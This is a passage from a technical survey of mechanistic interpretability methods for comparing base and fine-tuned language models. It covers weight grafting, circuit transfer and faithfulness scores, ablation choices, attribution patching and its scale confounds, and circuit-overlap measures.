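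Nief and colleagues also tried to separate the facts from the format of the task. Language models that learn "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with", a failure known as the reversal curse. The team trained one model on the facts in both orders and another on only one order, so the second model learned the format but not the reversed facts. They then copied weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output weights and feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. Without the output weights, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma. This comparison is more precise than one between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which may differ in how well they have learned the format as well as in which facts they have learned.

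The scoring was generous because it accepted answers that were not the model's top prediction. In one Gemma example with fine-tuned weights only at the last token, the model gave the correct answer, "Uta", a probability of 0.8% and gave "John" 90%. This still counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. The overall pattern was the same when only the top-ranked token counted as correct, although each pathway alone was weaker.

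The separate pathways also weakened when Nief and colleagues trained more gently, using a tenth of the original learning rate, no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and some general text mixed in. The combined graft still worked, but each half had less effect on its own. The separate pathways were also weaker than with the synthetic facts when they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewrites of each. Strong training may make the pathways more redundant, much as Loos and Eberle found with high learning rates.

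### Combinations that neither checkpoint contains

Every partial transplant creates a new model, whose behaviour need not lie between that of the two checkpoints. Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafted models were better calibrated than fine-tuned ones. On single-sentence tasks, the grafted models' average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned models.

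Model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, gives more extreme examples. *Weight Patching* reports that Llama-2-13B scored 23.6% on IFEval, while a coding model and an instruction-following model fine-tuned from it scored 23.6% and 35.5%. Averaging the two fine-tuned models' weights gave 40.3%, and weighting each component by its weight-patching score gave 54.0%. The second merge's gain over the base model was about 2.5 times the instruction-following model's gain. Merges can also do worse than all of their sources. Adding the weight changes of the instruction-following and mathematics models to the base model gave 4.3% on the HumanEval coding benchmark, although the two models scored 30.5% and 14.0% and the base model 18.9%. Transplanting one head is a much smaller change, but these results show that weight changes can interact strongly.

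Grafting at particular tokens has similar problems. Some of Nief and colleagues' grafted models gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the", perhaps because the mixture of weights made their predictions uncertain. Using more fine-tuned weights didn't always help. When the prompt included the film's title, using fine-tuned weights at the title as well as at the first actor's name improved GPT-2 XL, barely affected Llama and Pythia, and made Gemma worse.

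A transplant can even make a change seem responsible for an improvement it did not contribute to. Suppose fine-tuning doubles A's gain and halves B's, so that their product stays at 1, while a separate component C starts adding 1 to the output. The output rises from 1 to 2 entirely because of C. But transplanting only A's weights into the base model also raises the output to 2, so A appears to account for the whole improvement. Transplanting A and B together gives an output of 1, which shows that their changes cancel. A similar problem could arise if fine-tuning changed both how A encodes information and how B reads it.

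As with activations, it helps to run the test in reverse by putting base weights back into the fine-tuned model. In this example, restoring C's base weights removes the whole improvement. Restoring A's base weights lowers the output from 2 to 1.5, so A still looks partly responsible. Only restoring A and B together shows that the improvement doesn't depend on them.

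## Does the base model's circuit still work in the fine-tuned model?

Patching and transplanting both mix two checkpoints, and the hybrid may behave like neither of them. Circuit transfer avoids this because only a list of components passes from one checkpoint to the other:

1. Find a circuit for the task in the base model.
2. Keep the same heads or edges in the fine-tuned model, and ablate the rest.
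3. Score the ablated model on the task.
4. Divide by the full fine-tuned model's score to get the circuit's faithfulness.

The test runs the listed components with the fine-tuned model's own weights. A high score therefore shows that those components are enough for the task after fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning left them unchanged. Fine-tuning could change every weight in a head, and the circuit would still pass if the head kept doing something useful in it. For example, two checkpoints would both pass even if their S-Inhibition Heads sent a name in one and a position in the other.

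If circuits transfer, researchers can save a lot of work. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model has memorised, and found that instruction tuning keeps the same heads but makes them give less weight to short, unsupported claims. It argues that methods calibrated on a base model, such as steering individual heads, should therefore still work on the instruction-tuned version.

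### The 72-head circuit

Prakash and colleagues found their box-tracking circuit in Llama-7B by path patching. This method ranks heads but gives no cutoff, so they took the top 90 and then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. To test the circuit, they replaced every other head's output with its mean and left every MLP layer running. They then kept the same 72 heads in the three fine-tuned models.

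| Model | Full-model accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness | Accuracy with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The last column averages ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position as the real circuit. They score below 0.14, the score expected from guessing among the seven objects, so these ablated models apparently seldom name any of the objects. The MLP layers and a random set of 72 heads are therefore not enough to do the task. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the circuit, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does. In that study, random heads did about as badly as no heads.

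### Total performance and the fine-tuning gain

A faithfulness of 0.89 means that the 72 heads reach 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy, which includes what Llama-7B could already do. The share of the improvement that the circuit reaches is

(0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.07 / 0.16 ≈ 44%

For FLoat-7B, the share is 0.06/0.16, or about 38%. If the 72 heads had not improved, they would still have scored 0.66 in Goat-7B, and their faithfulness would have been 0.80. With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these shares are rough, but clearly well below 100%. The same heads do better after arithmetic training, as expected if fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, but over half of the gain depends on other heads.

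Vicuna-7B hardly improved at the task, so its faithfulness of 0.97 shows only that the circuit survived training on conversations.

The ratio can also hide damage to the circuit. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the ratio to compare how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning preserve a base model's circuits. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the full model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40 and the base circuit's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.38. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95, although it has lost more than half of its accuracy. Reporting the circuit's own accuracy in both checkpoints would reveal the loss.

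A circuit can have high faithfulness even when the model is bad at the task, because faithfulness measures how well the circuit matches its own model, whatever that model's accuracy. The circuits that Wang, Hu and colleagues found in their mathematics models had faithfulness above 80% on most tasks, both before and throughout fine-tuning. The lowest value before fine-tuning was 77.5%, on addition and subtraction.

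### The 175-head circuits

Prakash and colleagues conclude from the 175-head circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B that fine-tuning inserted additional components. Circuit size alone is weak evidence for this, because they started from the top 200 heads in those two models and only the top 90 in Llama-7B. Running the larger circuits in all four models is more informative.

| Model | Full-model accuracy | With Goat-7B's 175 heads | With FLoat-7B's 175 heads |
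|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

If Goat-7B's extra heads only became useful through fine-tuning, keeping them in Llama-7B should not help. Yet switching from the 72 heads to Goat-7B's 175 raises accuracy by 0.11 in Llama-7B, compared with 0.08 in Goat-7B. Most of these heads may therefore have been useful already. FLoat-7B's list fits the original conclusion better, since it adds only 0.03 in Llama-7B and 0.10 in FLoat-7B. (Each of the larger circuits contains only 54 of the original 72 heads, so switching lists also removes some heads.)

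Llama-7B is more accurate when it runs with only the heads in Goat-7B's circuit than when all its heads are active. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the ablated heads normally make the correct object less likely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* similarly finds a 189-head circuit that outperforms the full model, and attributes this to heads in late layers that suppress the correct answer.

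The full model's gain in accuracy is the circuit's gain plus the change in what all the other heads contribute. With Goat-7B's circuit, accuracy rises from 0.77 in Llama-7B to 0.81 in Goat-7B, a gain of 0.04. The other heads lower accuracy by 0.11 in Llama-7B and raise it by 0.01 in Goat-7B, which accounts for the remaining 0.12 of the full model's 0.16 gain. Arithmetic training may therefore have helped Goat-7B largely by reducing interference from heads outside its circuit. But with FLoat-7B's circuit, the gain from Llama-7B to FLoat-7B is still 0.13, so reduced interference explains little there. How much of the improvement comes from reduced interference depends on which circuit we use, even though the two arithmetic models had the same training data.

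Like the IOI circuit, FLoat-7B's circuit is incomplete. Removing all 68 Value Fetcher heads from the full model leaves an accuracy of 0.51, while removing them from the 175-head circuit leaves 0.08.

### Transferring edges instead of heads

Keeping a whole head preserves all its connections, so the box-tracking results can't show whether fine-tuning rewired them. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested transfer at the level of individual connections, or edges. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. They turned 100 factual questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine showing a low or high number. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number.

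The score m is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the irrelevant number. For each model, Owusu and colleagues ranked all edges by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on m. They then ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked edges, and gave all other edges their values from the prompt with the number. Faithfulness was

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

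where C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with no edges kept. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully restores the control score.

For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruction-tuned circuits shared 64–66% of their edges (a Jaccard overlap of 0.47–0.49) when each circuit contained the top 5% of edges. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits of that size when the edges are chosen using either the model's own ranking or that of its base or tuned counterpart.

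| Evaluated model | Low number, own ranking | Low number, counterpart's ranking | High number, own ranking | High number, counterpart's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.998 | 1.103 |
| Qwen tuned | 0.890 | 1.863 | 1.066 | 0.875 |
| Llama base | 0.678 | 0.405 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| Llama tuned | 0.408 | 0.166 | 0.864 | 0.571 |

Random sets of edges scored about 0 in every case, so the transferred rankings contain useful information. Three of the four transfers worked well with high numbers of edges, but none did with low numbers. The score of 1.863 also counts as a failure, because the circuit overshoots the control score by 86% of the gap. Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning preserves the broad pathways but changes which edges matter most.

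The low number shifted m by 1.28 logits in the Qwen base model but by only 0.12 in the Llama base model. Qwen's drop from 0.917 to 0.291 is therefore about 0.8 logits, while Llama's drop from 0.678 to 0.405 is about 0.03 logits, which is hardly worth explaining.

Transfers within one model also varied a lot. In the tuned Qwen model, applying the high-number ranking to low-number prompts gave a faithfulness of 1.743, and the reverse gave 0.461. In the tuned Llama model, the high-number ranking did better on low-number prompts (0.807) than the ranking made for those prompts (0.408). Low- and high-number circuits in the same model shared 66–71% of their edges, only slightly more than base and tuned circuits did. Some of the failed transfers may therefore reflect unstable rankings rather than the effects of instruction tuning.

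Owusu and colleagues also summarise each ranking by the area under its faithfulness curve, from 0% to 100% of edges kept. On this measure, transfer between base and tuned models looks much better, at 0.903–0.985. But the measure is insensitive to small circuits, since the result at 5% of edges counts for only about 4% of the total. It also limits each faithfulness value to between 0 and 1, so an overshoot counts as perfect. This is why the tuned Qwen model scores slightly higher on low-number prompts with the base ranking (0.976) than with its own (0.962), despite the value of 1.863 in the table. Even a ranking that recovers nothing until more than half of the edges are back scores 0.25, because the curve must reach 1 when all edges are kept. Most of the random rankings scored close to 0.25.

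### How the ablation changes the score

The ablation method can change a circuit's faithfulness score as much as switching checkpoints does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with mean values at specific token positions. When they ablated edges instead, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from another prompt (resample ablation) instead of means, and when they ablated every token position. Computing the means over more prompts raised the score.

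The average also hid large differences between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave much higher results than dividing one average by the other.

Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies between the reference prompts and keep information that is constant, while zero ablation removes both. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt, so the circuit must include that edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

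The choice of ablation can have a very large effect. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that adding the same kind of extra edges to a core circuit for copying text raised accuracy by 0.756 under resample ablation, 0.141 under mean ablation and 0.004 under zero ablation. Zero ablation left the model near chance with or without the extra edges. Which ablation gives the higher score also varies. The IOI circuit scored lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, although the resulting circuits were less complete.

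Fine-tuning can add a constant shift to activations, which complicates mean ablation when comparing checkpoints. If experimenters compute the means from the fine-tuned model, the ablated heads still output that shift, and any benefit from it counts towards the circuit. Using means from the base model would remove the shift but mix the two checkpoints, which circuit transfer is supposed to avoid.

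Unablated components have a similar effect. The box-tracking test left all of the fine-tuned model's MLP layers active. If arithmetic training improved those layers, part of the rise from 0.66 to 0.73 is due to them rather than to the 72 heads.

Subtracting a baseline, as the anchoring study does, corrects for performance that remains without the circuit. But the baseline depends on the type of ablation. In a task where Pythia-2.8B must choose which of three sports an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues found that mean ablation of the whole model left about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation left 0%, because the replacement values came from an athlete who plays a different sport.

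The baseline also has to ablate the circuit and everything the circuit test ablates, but leave the rest of the model intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons with all attention heads and the first 16 MLP layers intact, but its baseline ablates every head and neuron. If the full model scores 10, the baseline scores 0, and the intact parts alone score 6, a circuit with no neurons would have a faithfulness of 0.6.

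No single ablation is correct for every purpose, so it helps to repeat a transfer test with several. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) responds to Miller and colleagues by measuring the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in two directions. If the base circuit does worse in the fine-tuned model under every reasonable ablation, the choice of ablation is less likely to be the reason.

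Removing the circuit from the full model is another useful check. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These heads had high faithfulness when zeros replaced all the other heads' outputs, but removing them did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. Their high faithfulness could have come from redundancy, or from silencing other heads that interfered with the answer.

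## When can attribution scores be compared across checkpoints?

Owusu and colleagues ranked edges by attribution scores, which estimate every edge's effect at once, to choose which ones to transfer. An edge's score can rise after fine-tuning even if the edge has not become stronger, because the score also depends on how steeply the model's output responds to changes in general, which fine-tuning can alter without altering the circuit.

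### From patching to a gradient

Let M be a metric such as the logit difference. Component u writes z_u on the clean prompt and z′_u on the corrupted prompt. To patch the edge from u to v exactly, we replace z_u with z′_u in v's input only, and measure how far M falls. If M were a linear function of v's input, the fall would equal the change in the input multiplied by the slope. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses this product as an estimate:

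score(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ∇_v M

Here ∇_v M is the gradient of M with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. A positive score means the edge supports the right answer. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it ignores curvature.

Attribution patching gets all the activation differences from one forward pass on each prompt in a pair, and all the gradients from one backward pass. Exact patching would need a separate run for each edge, or 32,491 runs per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small.

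Edge attribution patching (EAP) is less accurate than exact patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP's estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates correlated weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value. Yet across three tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better overall than a much slower method based on exact patching. EAP scores can therefore be useful for finding important edges even when their sizes are wrong.

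### Averaging the gradient along a path

A first-order estimate fails badly where the metric is nearly flat. Suppose the metric M is the probability a model gives the right one of two answers, p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit difference. If a patch lowers d from 4 to −4, p falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a drop of 0.964. But the slope of p at d = 4 is 0.018, and multiplying it by the change of 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.14.

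Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two states. With five evenly spaced points (d = −2.4, −0.8, 0.8, 2.4 and 4), the average slope is about 0.12 and the estimate is 0.957.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this to edges. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings, x and x′, in n steps:

score(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/n) Σ ∇_v M(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to n

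The averaging uses n = 5. It also allows metrics based on KL divergence from the clean predictions. When nothing has been patched, that divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

EAP-IG blends the whole input, so its path differs from the one that a patch to a single edge would follow, and more steps would not make its scores exact. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, always higher than EAP's, but their total error was not consistently smaller. EAP-IG ranked edges better only within roughly the top 50, but this was often enough to produce much more faithful circuits. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

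### How scale changes the scores

Suppose fine-tuning only doubles all the logits, for example by doubling the gain of the final normalisation. The top answer to every prompt stays the same, as does everything the model computes before that step. But the gradient of the logit difference doubles, which doubles every edge's score without changing how the edges rank.

A probability metric can move the other way. The slope of p with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at a logit difference of 1 and 0.018 at 4. An edge that adds 0.1 to the logit difference in both checkpoints appears to have about one-eleventh the effect in the more confident one.

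If fine-tuning doubles the logits, an edge that adds 0.1 to a logit difference of 2 in the base model adds 0.2 to a logit difference of 4 in the fine-tuned model. The edge's score doubles if the metric is the logit difference, but falls by two thirds, from 0.0105 to 0.0035, if the metric is probability.

The same flattening happens inside the model, because attention weights come from a similar function. If fine-tuning makes a head attend more strongly to one token, the gradient through its attention shrinks, and the edges that determine where it attends get lower scores. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as a common reason attribution misses important components. Its remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and to use the gradient only for the computation that follows.

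When fine-tuning scales all logits equally, the simplest way to make scores comparable is to measure them in logit difference and divide each by that checkpoint's gap in logit difference between clean and corrupted prompts. If all the logits double, the score and the gap both double, so the ratio stays the same. This doesn't help if fine-tuning changes the scale more on some prompts than others, and the ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small.

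### Prompts that test the two checkpoints differently

The gap can also differ because the corrupted prompt affects one checkpoint more. Suppose both checkpoints have a logit difference of 3 on the clean prompt, but the corrupted prompt lowers it to 0 in the base model and −3 in the fine-tuned model. A component that carries all the relevant information would score about 3 in the base model and 6 in the fine-tuned model, even though their logit differences on the clean prompt are the same.

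Dividing by the gap removes this difference, but the corruption may still remove different information from the two checkpoints. For the IOI task, Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, so the prompt gives little evidence for one original name over the other. Zhang and Nanda replaced it with "Mary", which reverses the answer. A change in scores is more convincing if it appears with both corruptions.

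Unequal accuracy causes a more basic problem. If the base model is guessing, its scores mostly reflect how it reaches wrong answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues faced this in their mathematics experiments, where they compared circuits before and after fine-tuning by keeping the edges that scored above the 95th percentile. A percentile cutoff adjusts for overall scale, but it keeps the same share of edges even from a checkpoint in which no edge contributes much to the task.

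Restricting the comparison to prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly, preferably with similar logit differences, makes attribution scores more comparable. But it excludes the prompts on which fine-tuning corrected the answer, which are often the reason for the study, so it makes sense to report those separately.

Chat templates make it difficult to give both checkpoints the same prompt. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to look for attention heads that post-training adds to a model's reasoning circuit. For the model before post-training, the clean prompt included an opening in its own style, such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted prompt included a reasoning model's opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, they swapped the two. The circuits therefore explain different changes in the predictions, so some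 heads may look new because of the swap.

The ablation results were inconclusive. Disabling some of the new heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a similar ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Running both versions of the prompt through both models would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. Neither version would be neutral, though, because each model is more familiar with one of the two styles.

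A fine-tuned model usually inherits its base model's tokeniser, but developers may add tokens that mark speakers or reasoning. These shift later tokens and give attention heads new positions to attend to. To compare scores, researchers can match tokens by their role in the prompt (the last token of the subject, say) instead of their position number, and sum scores only over tokens that both prompts contain. However, that sum leaves out the template tokens, where many of Minder and colleagues' chat-only features are active.

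A task that works for one model family may be unusable for another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) omits some comparisons on a task about years because the task requires patching a two-digit number as one token, and Gemma's tokeniser splits those numbers.

### Normalisation layers

If fine-tuning doubles the norm of the residual stream, normalisation roughly halves the effect of a component whose output hasn't changed. The gradient with respect to that output halves, and so does the component's attribution score. If every component's output also doubled, the larger activation differences would cancel the smaller gradients, and the scores would stay the same.

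Reporting the sizes of the activation differences and the gradients separately shows which of them changed a score, but not whether the change was part of what the model learned or a side effect. Holding the normalisation fixed at its clean value would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure, because a real patch also changes the size of the residual stream.

### Does reinforcement learning activate more pathways?

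*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) centres on a comparison of raw magnitudes. It covers four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a model trained on example solutions and a further-trained version of that model. Three of the further-trained versions were trained with online reinforcement learning (the algorithms GRPO or PPO), in which the model generates new answers during training and learns from their rewards. The fourth was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

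The team did not use corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matching clean and corrupted prompts are hard to construct for behaviour with many steps, such as solving a mathematics problem. Instead, Zhang, Hao and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each edge's contribution to zero:

score = −O · ∇_H L

O is the output of an earlier attention or feed-forward layer, H is a later layer's input, and L is the model's average cross-entropy loss on the solution it wrote itself. They cut each solution off after a fraction α of the average length, and summarised the scores of 100 pairs of solutions at a time with three statistics:

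- Activation intensity is the average absolute score over all edges and solutions.
- Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the absolute scores, which is higher when the scores are spread over more bins.
- Distribution kurtosis is higher when a few extreme edges dominate the scores.

The results on the MATH benchmark with α = 0.1 are typical.

| Model pair | Later training | Intensity (×10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
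|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 11.0 → 13.1 | 0.172 → 0.247 | 357 → 223 |
| Mistral | PPO | 6.76 → 7.71 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 451 → 307 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 6.95 → 6.90 | 0.160 → 0.134 | 544 → 483 |

Intensity rose by 14–24% in the three online pairs and hardly changed in the DPO pair. But on the College Math dataset, DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell at the three shorter cut-offs and rose by only 2% at the longest. Zhang, Hao and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning engages more pathways, strengthens their signals and makes their use more varied.

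The design includes only questions that both models answered correctly, and cuts both solutions at the same length. These controls are useful, but the first excludes at least 82.5% of College Math questions for the Mistral model, which solved 17.5% of them before reinforcement learning.

Multiplying every score by the same number could explain the higher intensity, but it would leave kurtosis unchanged, so the lower kurtosis shows that the relative sizes of the edges' scores changed. Kurtosis also fell in the DPO pair, without any clear rise in intensity, so the two changes may have different causes. The entropy result adds less evidence than it seems to, because of how entropy depends on the histogram's bins. If the bins span each model's own range of scores, entropy depends heavily on the same extreme edges as kurtosis, and if the bins are fixed, it also depends on scale.

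The intensity result is hard to interpret because, with this loss, scores fall as a model assigns higher probability to its own text. For a choice between two tokens, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit difference has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target token. This magnitude is 0.27 at a logit difference of 1 and 0.018 at 4.

The Mistral results suggest how large this effect can be. On MATH, the average score before reinforcement learning was 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 0.03, about 700 times lower than at α = 0.1. A plausible explanation is that the model's solutions begin with stock phrases that it predicts almost perfectly. It surely doesn't use its pathways 700 times less at the start of a solution. After PPO, the score at α = 0.03 was nearly four times higher, possibly because the model was slightly less certain of those phrases.

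This confound could also hide a real increase. Reinforcement learning often makes models more certain of their own answers, which would lower the scores. Comparing the two models' average losses would show whether the confound raises or lowers the scores here.

The two models also read different text, since each read its own solution. Scoring both models on both solutions would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text. All four combinations are necessary because a model's predictions tend to be less certain on text that another model wrote. Intensity also uses absolute values, so it counts edges that oppose the chosen token as well as edges that support it. If the scores of two edges change from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2, intensity doubles but their combined effect is still zero.

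Zhang, Hao and colleagues tried to show that the internal changes cause the improvement in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Intensity and complexity peaked higher at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, and accuracy reached 51.2% at 0.6 compared with about 36.5% at 1.0. This shows that the statistics rise when training goes well, but not that stronger pathways caused the higher accuracy, because temperature affects everything the model learns. A causal test would have to intervene on the pathways themselves.

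A different method also gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning generally recruits many more components. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* used learned masks to select the heads a model needs for a task, and found about 296 heads after reinforcement learning, compared with 297 in the base model, though it studied different models and tasks.

The study is good evidence that online reinforcement learning changed the distribution of first-order scores, but only weak evidence that the models use more pathways or use them more strongly.

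### Magnitudes, shares, ranks and signs

The appropriate comparison depends on what may have changed between the checkpoints. The table shows invented scores for three edges in a base model and two fine-tuned models. One fine-tuned model has doubled logits, and in the other, fine-tuning strengthened only edge A.

| Edge | Base | All logits doubled | Only A strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8 |
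| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Raw magnitudes can show whether an edge has a larger effect in logits in one checkpoint than in another if the prompts are identical and the checkpoints have similar logit differences on both the clean and the corrupted prompts. Edge A's score of 8 alone doesn't distinguish the two fine-tuned models.

Each edge's share of the total absolute score distinguishes the two cases. A's share stays at 57% when all logits double and rises to 73% when only A becomes stronger. But shares have to add up to 100%, so B's share falls from 29% to 18% in the second case even though its effect is unchanged. A smaller share therefore doesn't mean that an edge became weaker. The relative change (fine-tuned − base)/(fine-tuned + base) doesn't correct for scale, because it equals 1/3 for every edge when all logits double.

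Ranks are useful for choosing which edges to investigate when the sizes of the scores are unreliable. They don't reflect changes that leave the order intact, as in both fine-tuned models here. When researchers average a probability metric over prompts, ranks can also change even though each edge contributes the same amount in logits. Suppose edge A adds 0.10 to the logit difference on one prompt, and edge B adds 0.08 on another. Both prompts have a logit difference of 1 in the base model, so A ranks higher. If fine-tuning raises only the first prompt's logit difference to 4 and leaves both edges' contributions in logits unchanged, A's score falls elevenfold and B ranks higher.

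Agreement over the whole ranking is also not very informative, because most edges hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's full ranking agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG's did, even though EAP-IG usually found circuits that were at least as faithful. Comparing only the top edges avoids this problem, but measuring their overlap has its own problems.

Multiplying scores by a positive number doesn't change their signs, so signs can be compared even when two checkpoints' scores are on different scales. If an edge goes from clearly positive to clearly negative, it may have switched from supporting the right answer to opposing it, which comparing absolute values would miss. The sign of a score near zero is unreliable because a small error can reverse it. For all four comparisons, the difference between checkpoints should also exceed the variation between repeated runs on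 one checkpoint.

### Why the leading scores need exact patching

None of these comparisons corrects the error in the first-order estimate, and that error can differ between checkpoints. Zhang and Wang measured this error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, it averaged 20% in Llama-3.1-8B, 36% in Pythia-410M and 44% in GPT-2. These models come from different families, but the source of the error suggests that fine-tuning could change it too.

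If δ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation, the error is

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The first term depends on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of this response was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched component itself, and almost unrelated to it. Fine-tuning later layers could therefore change the error for an earlier component even if that component's weights and activations stayed the same.

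In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th for the IOI task by exact patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. If the estimate happened to be accurate in a fine-tuned checkpoint, the head would misleadingly appear new in a comparison of the top 20 heads by attribution.

Zhang and Wang flag such cases with the ratio of the second-order term to the estimate, |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|), which was 1.32 for this head. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Adding the second-order term to the estimate usually helps, and moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th, but it can overshoot. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the average error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

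Exact patching of the top-ranked edges is more reliable than comparing their attribution scores. A researcher can take the top 50 edges from each checkpoint and patch every edge on either list in both checkpoints. This takes at most 100 patched runs per prompt pair in each checkpoint, and it directly measures the effects of edges that ranked high in one checkpoint but low in the other.

Important edges may still be missing from both lists, for example because positive and negative effects cancel in the gradient. *AtP* patches random groups of the remaining components to get a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact results from a few prompts to learn the typical error in the estimate for each component, then corrects for it on other prompts. It would be safer to learn these corrections separately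 for each checkpoint.

Exact patching removes the approximation error but none of the other confounds. If fine-tuning doubles the logits, the exact effects double too. A poorly matched corrupted prompt still confounds the comparison. Exact effects also include any compensation by later components, which may differ between the checkpoints.

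## How is the overlap of two separately discovered circuits measured?

Researchers can also search for a circuit in each checkpoint separately and count the heads or edges that the two circuits share. Unlike circuit transfer, this method doesn't run one checkpoint's circuit in the other, so it shows how much the circuits overlap but not whether they work the same way.

### Jaccard overlap and containment

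The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, so it can't reach 1 when the sets differ in size. If Llama-7B's 72-head box-tracking circuit lay inside Goat-7B's 175-head circuit, J would be 72/175, or 0.41, even though fine-tuning had kept every original head.

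Dividing by the size of the smaller set avoids this:

|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

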